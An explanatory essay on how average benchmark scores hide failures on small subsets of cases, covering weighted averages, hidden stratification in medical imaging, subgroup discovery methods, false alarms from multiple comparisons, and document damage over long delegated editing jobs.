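# How average scores in AI evaluation hide failures on the cases people most need to delegate

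## What does an average score measure, and how can it hide a failure?

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems usually compare them by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a rule for marking the answers. A test case is one question or piece of work, such as a word problem, a bug to fix in a program, or a patient's history that calls for a diagnosis. Where the rule marks each answer right or wrong, the usual summary is accuracy, the percentage of cases the system gets right. Most benchmarks produce one average of this kind, the headline score, which developers put in their announcements.

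A system can have a high average score and still fail most of the time on some small group of cases. This matters a great deal if those are the cases people most want to delegate, but hardly at all if nobody would use the system on them or if anyone could easily spot the mistakes.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the correct one exactly. No test can contain every possible word problem, so the items are a sample, and what the score shows depends heavily on how the builders chose them. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, they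 used only datasets that were already available, and in another 27.0% they used such datasets for part of the test. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks involved any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that reuses a calculator-free mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

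Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that results also depend on testers' choices about the prompt, the marking method and the provider through which they access the model. Those problems affect individual marks, but averaging causes a separate problem that would remain even if every mark were accurate.

### The headline score as a weighted sum

Call a group of test cases that share a feature (a topic, a difficulty level, a type of patient) a subset, and divide the test so that every case falls into exactly one. If subset $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test, and the system's accuracy on it is $a_g$, then the headline score is

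$$S = \sum_g w_g \, a_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

This sum always gives the same number as counting the right answers and dividing by the number of cases. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses the same sum and illustrates it with a biology test that covers microbiology, animals and plants. If one of these fields dominates the test, a model that is good only at that field gets a high score in "biology".

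A subset can therefore change the average score by no more than its share of the test. If a subset makes up 5% of the test, failing every case in it rather than solving them all lowers the score by only five percentage points.

Whoever builds the test determines the shares $w_g$, while the accuracies $a_g$ depend on the system being tested. Sometimes the builder sets the shares openly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted headline score, combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) weighted at 25% each. A set of 91 office-project tasks counts for 15% of the total, as does a set of 3,000 open-answer questions. Equal category weights are a sensible default, but they don't describe any particular person's workload.

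One of these totals can combine widely different category scores. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 and scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. Part of this spread probably reflects differences in test difficulty and scoring. Still, an office that wants help with reports and a laboratory that wants help with data analysis would be wrong to draw the same conclusion from the total.

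Often nobody chose each subgroup's share of the test set. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) deals with scores that depend on whatever mixture of subgroups ended up there. It gives medical imaging as a field where high averages can coexist with subgroup failures, and where the test data may have no subgroup labels.

A headline score usually averages over other things besides subsets:

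- Over subsets, strength on one topic makes up for weakness on another.
- Over repeated attempts, a system that solves every task two times out of three gets the same score as one that always solves the same two-thirds of the tasks and never the rest (Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of one coding test three times each and pools the results).
- Over the steps of a long job, a system can get 99% of the steps right and still deliver a wrong result, because one bad step can spoil everything after it.

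### A worked example

A delegated case is a piece of work that a person gives to an AI system instead of doing it themselves. The deployment distribution is the mix of cases on which people use a system, which may differ from the mix in the test. An invented example shows how much this difference can matter.

Suppose two systems take a test of 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine, 150 are moderate and 50 are hard to check, meaning that a user would struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The last column shows how cases might be distributed in deployment.

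| Subset | Share of the test | System A | System B | Share of delegated cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 80% | 98% | 95% | 30% |
| Moderate | 15% | 90% | 88% | 30% |
| Hard to check | 5% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

With the test's shares as weights, System A scores 0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 93.9% and System B scores 93.2%, so A would rank above B. With the shares of delegated cases, A scores 0.30 × 98 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.40 × 40 = 72.4% and B scores 86.9%, though neither system has changed. A gives 276 wrong answers per thousand delegated cases, and B gives 131.

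A deployment share of 40% is a strong assumption, but B overtakes A at a much lower share. If the hard-to-check share grows while routine and moderate cases stay in the same proportion to each other as in the test, the two average scores are equal when that share reaches about 6.6%, compared with 5% in the test. This small increase is enough because A has only a slight advantage on many cases but trails by 40 points on the hard-to-check ones.

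A's 0.7-point lead on 1,000 cases could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about one point if the two systems' errors are independent. The 40-point gap on the hard-to-check cases is more than four standard errors wide, even though it rests on only 50 cases. The test therefore provides solid evidence that B is better on the hard-to-check cases and almost none that A is better overall, yet a reader who saw only the average scores would conclude that A is better. Readers seldom get the information they need to notice this, since Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

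Worst-group accuracy is an alternative summary that doesn't use the shares. It is a system's accuracy on the subset where it does worst, which is 40% for System A and 80% for System B. Researchers who report it usually report average accuracy too, and they still have to choose weights for that average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the sizes of the groups in the training data as the weights.

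Measured gaps between the two figures can be large. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), a model with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 55% and a worst-group accuracy of 8%. The average is low, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the model is wrong more than nine times out of ten on one group. An earlier result is closer to the invented example because its averages were good. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), training aimed at the worst group, combined with stronger safeguards against overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Average accuracy stayed high, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed most of the improvement.

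### How far test shares are from real work

The 5% in the example is made up, but real tests can be compared with real work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting in software such as a web browser. They used a language model to match the tasks to occupations in a US government database, and two human annotators checked a sample of the matches. The tasks are concentrated heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so agents could in principle do it.

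Employment only roughly approximates the deployment distribution. Programmers may well delegate far more of their work to AI than lawyers do, in which case the tests are less skewed than they look. Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to benchmark builders favouring tasks that are easy to specify and whose results are easy to verify. If that is right, hard-to-check work is likely to make up a small share of the test however often people delegate it, because work that is hard for a builder to mark is often hard for a user to check.

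Changing the mix of questions moves scores substantially on some existing benchmarks and very little on others. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 36 models to sort the questions of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters, then removed overly similar questions so that no cluster dominated. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, often by more than chance would explain. The clusters depend on the method that produced them, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer the pruning as a diagnostic and don't recommend it for building tests. Still, the results show that readers can't tell from the headline score alone how much it depends on the mix of questions.

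In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that there is reason to expect the mismatch to make the systems look better than they are. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the things the model knows, and it has to interpolate between them, so long spans are dangerous. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who counts each span once gets an average of 5 metres. Someone who walks across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In general, the experienced average exceeds the plain one by a factor of $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$, where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. Here CV is 0.6 and the factor is 1.36. If the pylons are placed at random, the factor is 2. Doubling the number of pylons halves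 every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones.

Gans applies this to well-known benchmarks. The overall score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, doesn't weight subjects by how often they come up in use. HELM tests models across many scenarios, and averaging those scenarios equally creates the same problem. Gans prefers to correct this by keeping the score for each subject and replacing the benchmark's weights with weights estimated from usage logs, the same calculation that turned 93.9% into 72.4% above.

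The correction formula holds whatever people use the system for. The claim that the average makes a system look better than it is in use also assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, regardless of where the pylons stand. That assumption is doubtful. Developers have the most training data on subjects that people write about a lot, and people probably ask about those subjects a lot too. To the extent that they do, users spend more of their time on short spans, and the average could even make a system look worse than it is in use. Settling the question requires data on what people delegate.

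### Need, checkability and stakes

How often people delegate a kind of case affects how much it matters. Three other properties also matter, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

Need is how badly off a person would be on a case without the system's help. For example, someone who speaks no Korean may hear a Korean song and want to know what it is about. They can't find out without help, so need is high. They also can't tell a good translation from a bad one, and a wrong translation would make no difference to their life, so the case is low on the other two properties.

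Checkability is how likely a person is to catch a wrong output, and how much time or skill that takes. Putting twenty party guests in alphabetical order is highly checkable, because a misplaced name is easy to spot. The need to delegate it is low, since it takes two minutes by hand, and a mistake would matter little.

Stakes are the loss that follows if someone accepts a wrong output. If a tenant with a free afternoon asks for a summary of a long lease, her need is low because she could read the lease herself. Checkability is also low, because nothing in the summary would reveal a missing clause, and she would have to read the whole lease to find the omission. The stakes are high if the missing clause commits her to another year's rent.

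Other writers make similar but not identical distinctions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that someone might delegate. Its "criticality" is close to stakes, and its "verifiability", the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome, is close to checkability. It also lists reversibility separately, which distinguishes a drafted email from one already sent. However, it defines verifiability as a feature of the task, whereas checkability also depends on the person. A Korean speaker can check the translation of the song in a minute. Nothing on the list corresponds to need. Gans instead merges stakes and checkability into a single parameter, which is high when stakes are low or verification is easy. That keeps his model tractable, but it treats the lease and a risky payment with an obvious typo alike, even though a careful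 reader would catch the typo and miss the clause in the lease.

A single case can also have all of these properties. Suppose a parent abroad has a sick child and a medicine leaflet in a language they can't read, and asks an AI system for the dose. The parent needs the answer and can't judge whether it is right, and a wrong dose could hurt the child. If the parent believes a wrong answer, that is an undetected error, meaning a wrong output that the person accepts as right. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this mistake lowers the system's score by a tenth of a percentage point, as much as a misplaced name on the guest list does.

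## How are failing subsets found when nobody has labelled them?

A tester has to know which cases belong to a subset to compute a system's accuracy on it, and many datasets don't record that. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named the problem hidden stratification. The data contain subsets that nobody has identified, and a model may do much worse on some of them than its overall results suggest. Epidemiologists already used a related idea, "spectrum effects", to describe diagnostic tests that work better on some kinds of patient than on others. Some developers of medical imaging models had also reported results for subsets they chose in advance, such as different severities of an eye disease. The paper compared ways of looking for weak subsets that a dataset's labels don't show,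 and later papers repeatedly discuss one of its examples, the collapsed lung.

### One label for treated and untreated patients

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. CXR-14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, has labels for 14 conditions, and its "pneumothorax" label covers patients with and without a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a patient with a drain in place has already been diagnosed and is at almost no further risk from it.

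Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that another researcher had trained on CXR-14 to reproduce a well-known research system. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test set for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% of the time when there wasn't.

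The gap probably arose because the model had partly learned to recognise drains, which are easy to see and accompany most of the pneumothoraces in the data. Some of the gap would probably remain even if the model ignored drains, because small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and radiologists often miss them too.

Need and stakes are highest for the untreated patients, and the model's answer is hard to check if the doctor reading the X-ray is likely to miss the same thing. Somebody had to separate these patients from the rest to expose the problem. Reweighting the test by actual use wouldn't have exposed it, because the test images already reflect the patients with pneumothorax whom hospitals X-ray. A hospital that ran the model on every chest X-ray would see a similar majority of treated cases, so the reweighted average would look about as good as the original.

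### Completing the labels, auditing errors and clustering

The drain example came from error auditing, one of three methods that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe. A person reads through a model's right and wrong answers, looks for a feature that the wrong ones share, labels the whole test set for that feature and measures the difference in performance. This takes less work than labelling every feature, and it can reveal features that nobody had thought of. But the reviewer has to spot the pattern, which is harder when a subset is rare and produces few mistakes.

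In schema completion, experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance, label the test set with it and compute a result for each subclass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed the effect in a controlled setting using CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small everyday images in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. They trained a model on the broad classes alone. Its accuracy on the worst subclass of a broad class could be more than 30 percentage points below its accuracy on that class as a whole, even though all the subclasses were the same size.

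They then removed 75% of the dolphins from the training images. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the dolphins random labels instead cut accuracy on dolphins to 73%. Accuracy on mountains fell further, from 90% to 71% when images were removed and to 73% when labels were randomized.

The first two rows below show the results of the same approach on two sets of medical X-rays. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects.

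| X-rays | Measure | Whole set | Subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hip fractures (643 cases) | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Subtle fractures 90.0%; cervical fractures 91.1%; subtrochanteric fractures 95.7% |
| MURA, bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants 0.98; degenerative joint disease 0.76 |
| CXR-14, pneumothorax | AUC | 0.87 | With a drain 0.94; without a drain 0.77 |

The rarest cases in the table aren't always the hardest for models. Subtrochanteric fractures were the rarest kind of hip fracture, at 5%, and the model's sensitivity on them wasn't significantly below the overall figure. Metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal MURA images and were the easiest abnormality to detect, while degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% and was the hardest. Its signs are subtle, and 40% of the images that showed it were labelled "normal", probably because radiologists often leave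 unimportant findings out of their reports.

The MURA gap is also larger than the pneumothorax gap (0.15 versus 0.10, both relative to the whole set), but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter clinically because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. The size of a gap is a poor guide to its importance without some knowledge of the patients. In schema completion, experts apply that knowledge at the start, but they can only label the subclasses they think of, the labelling takes a lot of their time, and a new treatment can make the scheme out of date.

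Clustering by algorithm needs less of the experts' time. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, before giving an answer, and images that the network treats alike get similar lists. Within each class, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the standard k-means algorithm to sort these lists into two, three, four and five groups. For each number of groups, they picked the two groups of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose two groups lay furthest apart.

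For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist who compared the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, so a reviewer would have had almost no hint of the problem.

### Better clusters, and groups with names

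*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) developed clustering into a fuller method, GEORGE, and gave a reason to expect it to work. A model's answer depends only on its internal representation of the case, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of representations, the model would do equally well on both. If it does worse on one, the representations must differ, and the larger the accuracy gap, the more they must differ. A clustering algorithm may still fail to find the difference.

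GEORGE first trains an ordinary model on the coarse labels. It then compresses the model's representations to fewer dimensions, clusters them within each class and chooses the number of clusters automatically. Because k-means tended to miss small clusters, GEORGE also splits the clusters further to find them and discards splits that seem spurious. It uses the lowest accuracy on any cluster to estimate the lowest accuracy on any real subclass.

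Sohoni and colleagues tested this on datasets where they knew the subclasses but hid them from the method. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and 95% of each kind appear against the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to pick out blond people, and only 6% of the blond faces are male. In a set of handwritten digits with 95% of the eights removed, the task is to separate digits below 5 from the rest.

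| Ordinary model | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Modified digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

In all three cases, accuracy on the worst cluster is much closer to accuracy on the worst subclass than overall accuracy is. On Waterbirds and CelebA it is still more than 13 points too high, because the clusters are impure. The relevant CelebA cluster caught most of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of it, so easier faces raised its accuracy. Clustering with representations from a different model, trained beforehand on a very large set of images, gave a purer cluster and an estimate of 33.9%, which is too low. Those representations helped on CelebA but did worse than the original ones on the other datasets.

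On real photographs of skin lesions, the model's AUC for telling malignant from benign was 0.957. The clusters made it clear that about half the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them very easy to classify. Without those images, the AUC was 0.922. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also found a cluster mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, and the AUC on the biopsied lesions was 0.875. GEORGE had no labels for patches or biopsies. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a clinic that chose one cut-off score from the overall results would miss more cancers than it intended among the biopsied lesions.

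Clusters have no names, however, so a hospital told that a model does badly on "cluster 7" can't act on it until somebody works out what those cases have in common. Metadata such as the patient's age or the type of scanner would help, but they are often missing. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* states that testers need such metadata to evaluate subsets, and describes subset results as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

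*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPRA, a method for filling in missing metadata. CAPRA needs a small set of images with full metadata, from which it learns to estimate properties such as age group, sex, camera type and image quality. It adjusts the estimated probabilities until they match the known answers reasonably well. It can then estimate the error rate for each group in images with no metadata. It takes one property at a time because combining them (older women photographed with one particular camera, for instance) soon leaves too few cases in each group.

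On photographs of the retina, the widest gap in balanced accuracy was 18.2 points, between age groups. On skin lesions, it was 50.3 points, between parts of the body. CAPRA's groups matched the true age groups for 83.3% of the retinal photographs, compared with about 37% for two methods that grouped the images without metadata. On chest X-rays, one of those methods matched the true groups better than CAPRA, at 84.2% against 70.5%. The comparison somewhat favours CAPRA because it had labelled examples of the categories that the other methods had to find without labels. On the retinal photographs, metadata for only 2% to 5% of the data provided most of the benefit.

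Li and colleagues have so far tested CAPRA on four public datasets, and they ask for validation across more hospitals. By design, CAPRA can only report failures along properties that somebody has listed. If nobody had listed chest drains, it could not have reported the "no drain" group, whereas a plain clustering method might have found it. Using both approaches therefore seems more useful than choosing one.

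### How evenly is a language model's performance spread?

Questions in language benchmarks often lack useful labels too. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cluster them by "predictive similarity". They count two questions as similar if the model assigns much the same probabilities to possible words for both. They summarise the results in a single number, HARMONY, which they recommend reporting beside accuracy.

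Take the share $w_g$ and accuracy $a_g$ of each cluster, with $S$ the headline score and $k$ the number of clusters. Each cluster first gets a closeness value, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the headline score and shrinks towards 0 as the two move apart:

$$K_g = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_g - S}{b}\right)^2\right).$$

The constant $b$ sets how quickly it shrinks. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. Multiplying closeness by share and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives each cluster a mass $p_g$, and HARMONY is the normalised entropy of these masses:

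$$p_g = \frac{w_g K_g}{\sum_h w_h K_h}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_g p_g \log p_g.$$

$H$ is 1 if every cluster has the same mass and approaches 0 if one cluster holds nearly all the mass. A low value can mean that one topic dominates the test, that accuracies differ between topics, or both.

In the invented example, System A scored 40% on the hard-to-check cases and System B scored 80%, yet both get a HARMONY of 0.40. Even a system with identical accuracy on all three subsets would get only 0.56, because 80% of the test is routine. These low scores correctly indicate that the test is lopsided, but they give a buyer no reason to prefer B.

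HARMONY can also miss large gaps. Uzunoğlu and colleagues motivate the measure with the example of a model that scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, where the average describes neither field. If the two fields are the same size, each is 20 points from the average, so their masses are equal and HARMONY is a perfect 1. A reader looking for weak subsets needs the accuracy of each cluster.

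The main example in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' abstract is ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that they describe as overwhelmed by biology. Their detailed results for the Qwen3 models don't support this. Biology makes up 24.1% of the questions, less than the 32.6% in a cluster on general scientific principles. The largest Qwen3 model they tested scores between 79.9% and 87.2% on every cluster, so its overall score of 84.2% is a fair summary.

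College physics questions from MMLU are a better example. Qwen3-8B scores 57.8% overall, but gets all 12 questions on solid-state physics right and only 3 of 17 in a cluster on physical phenomena and their applications. Other contrasts in the same results are much weaker. The smaller Qwen3-4B beats Qwen3-14B by 83.3% to 66.7% on electromagnetism, but that cluster has only six questions, so the difference is one answer.

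### False alarms

The main objection to all these methods is that anyone who looks at enough subsets will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 90% on every kind of case, and a tester divides a test into 50 subsets of 40 cases each. The worst subset will more likely than not score 77.5% or lower. The tester would then report a weakness of at least 12.5 points that doesn't exist.

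Clustering increases the risk of finding subsets that aren't real, because an algorithm that picks the two groups with the most different error rates will return a pair even if the difference doesn't reflect a real subset. Sohoni and colleagues found that asking for too many clusters produced spurious ones and made estimates of worst-case performance unstable and too pessimistic.

*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup with confidence intervals. This is good practice, but ordinary intervals aren't enough after a search, because they don't account for the tester having picked the worst result. In the invented case, the tester picked the worst of 50 subsets, which had 31 right answers out of 40. The 95% interval runs from about 62% to 88% and excludes the true value of 90%.

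The tester can check for this by finding subsets in one part of the data and measuring them in another. The spurious subset's score will usually return to about 90%, while a real weakness will persist. Li and colleagues followed this principle by keeping photographs from handheld retinal cameras out of all calibration and tuning, and also ignored groups below a minimum size. Fresh data from the same hospital are less convincing than data from another one, because they reflect the same hospital practices as the original data.

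Another option is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This prevents most false alarms but also misses real problems. With 50 subsets of 40 cases, a one-sided test would flag a subset whose accuracy had really fallen to 80% only about one time in eleven. The correction is most useful when experts have already narrowed the search to a few subsets.

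Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, did this in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* for a commercial product that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. They chose four subsets, including patients without a drain, and in each tested how well the product detected ordinary pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax, which pushes the structures in the middle of the chest to one side. Because they ran eight tests, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00625. The product passed only if the data ruled out a drop in AUC of more than 0.05, so it couldn't pass on a small subset just because there were too few cases to reveal a problem.

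The product passed all eight tests, with an overall AUC of 0.981 for ordinary pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax. The drain problem is evidently avoidable, and Seah and colleagues credit the detailed training labels, which covered drains. They note that the largest drop was for patients who weren't upright, the only one of the four subset features without its own label. The evidence is weaker because the corresponding author worked for the manufacturer and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Also, in two of the eight comparisons the product did significantly better on the subset than overall, even after the correction. Seah and colleagues suspect this happened by chance because there were only 49 tension cases.

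Evaluators can also find a real gap but attribute it to the wrong characteristic. Patients who differ in age tend to differ in other ways, so a weakness that appears to concern age may concern something else. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* took this into account for models that classify patches of mammograms. The models were more likely to miss an abnormality that involved architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms.

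Expert review helps because a radiologist, for example, can judge whether a group of images has anything in common and whether a failure on it would hurt anyone. It is a poor substitute for fresh data, since people readily find explanations for chance patterns. It probably works best on subsets where a second measurement has already confirmed the failure.

How much evidence is needed before acting on a suspected failing subset depends on the action. Labelling another hundred X-rays wastes little effort if the suspicion is wrong, but retraining a model to do better on the subset can do more harm, even if the subset is real. When Sohoni and colleagues retrained their skin-lesion model to improve its results on the worst cluster, the overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927, while the AUC on the biopsied lesions rose only from 0.875 to 0.876.

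## What do averages hide in long delegated jobs?

The chest X-ray model's mistake about one patient didn't affect the next, but mistakes in a long job carry over. If an AI system keeps a club's accounts for a month, a wrong amount entered in the first week is still there in the fourth. An average over such jobs can still hide weak subjects, but it can also hide when the damage happens and whether it slightly affects every job or ruins a few.

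### Making an edit and then undoing it

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. Marking an edited document normally requires an expert to write a correct version for comparison. They avoided this by choosing reversible edits.

One of their examples starts with the real accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction asks the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense. The second, in a fresh session, asks it to merge the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so anything missing or changed is damage. Laban and colleagues call such a pair of edits a round trip, and they string ten of them together into a job of 20 interactions. If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_n$ is the version after $n$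 round trips, then the score after $2n$ interactions is

$$\mathrm{RS}@2n = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_n),$$

where sim is a measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1 (the results below are percentages).

Ordinary text comparison wouldn't work here, since 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter are the same amount, but changing 200 g to 800 g ruins the cake. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a program for each domain that extracts and compares the content of documents. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Generic similarity measures, including GPT 5.4's judgments, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

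The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), five to ten reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits don't require. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on the benchmark.

A round trip measures whether content survives, not quite whether the model did the work properly. If the model files a train ticket under office supplies, merging the files by date still puts the ticket back where it was, so the score is perfect even though the treasurer who asked for the categories got the ticket in the wrong one. The score also counts damage done during the merge, which wouldn't affect a treasurer who only wanted the split. A model could also get a perfect score by leaving the document alone, but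 Laban and colleagues checked that the models attempted the edits.

### Domains, steps and job length

On average, the 19 models lost half of the content by the end of the job. The best three finished with scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5. The table shows these three and two others. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Jobs with a critical failure |
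| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |

The final score is an average over domains, and scores vary widely between them. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. If the domains count about equally, its average in the other 41 must be around 76. Python programming was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19). More than 80% of the model and domain combinations ended at a score of 80 or below.

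The average therefore greatly understates how well models do for programmers and somewhat overstates how well they do for most other people. Models did better on code and on highly structured or repetitive files, such as molecules and chess games, than on recipes and fiction. Edits that reorganise a whole document, for instance by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, were harder than local ones.

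The mean score across jobs falls by a few points with each round trip, which makes the damage look gradual. In individual jobs, documents usually came through most round trips almost intact but then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total damage to these critical failures, and in their results for individual models the share ranges from 81% to 97%.

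For Gemini 3.1 Pro the share is 86.3%, which makes it possible to work out roughly what the average of 80.9 consists of. Critical failures account for about 16.5 of the 19.1 points lost. They occurred in only 38.1% of the jobs, so those jobs must have lost about 43 points each from critical failures alone. The remaining 2.6 points are spread over everything else. So roughly three jobs in five ended with a score in the high nineties or close to it, two in five ended in the fifties, and few can have ended anywhere near 81. (The sum ignores the possibility that a later edit repairs earlier damage, so the figures are approximate.)

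This pattern makes spot checks misleading. After the first round trip, only 6.5% of Gemini's jobs had failed critically. A user who checked the first result line by line would usually find little wrong and might reasonably stop checking, but in nearly a third of all jobs the first critical failure came later.

The kind of damage also affects whether a user who checks the work will notice it. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A user who counts the entries in a ledger will notice if twelve are missing, but not if twelve of the amounts have changed.

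Third, an average from a short test can hide how models perform on longer jobs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Extrapolating from the early scores would not have predicted this gap. If each round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first, GPT 5 would have ended at about 41 and Kimi at about 39. They ended about 7 and 25 points higher. Short tests can also get the order of models wrong. Gemini 3 Flash trailed Mistral Large 3 by 6.4 points after two interactions but finished level with it.

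Other factors that seem harmless in a short test matter in a long one. Removing the irrelevant documents improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20, and its final score with 10,000-token documents was 59.9. When Laban and colleagues extended the job to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits, the losses slowed but didn't stop, and GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7.

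### Would checking between steps prevent the damage?

One objection is that sensible people don't hand over a document 20 times without looking at it. Microsoft's researchers accept much of this. Their *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, which didn't measure whether the model completed the task or the user was satisfied. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and under 1% on average for Python. The researchers also expect commercial products to do better, since many combine a model with checking procedures and tools for a particular kind of document.

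Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Scores were 6 points lower on average with the tools, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. This may be partly because the tools made the models read two to five times as much text. The set-up was simple, and Microsoft warns against treating it as representative of products built for a specific job.

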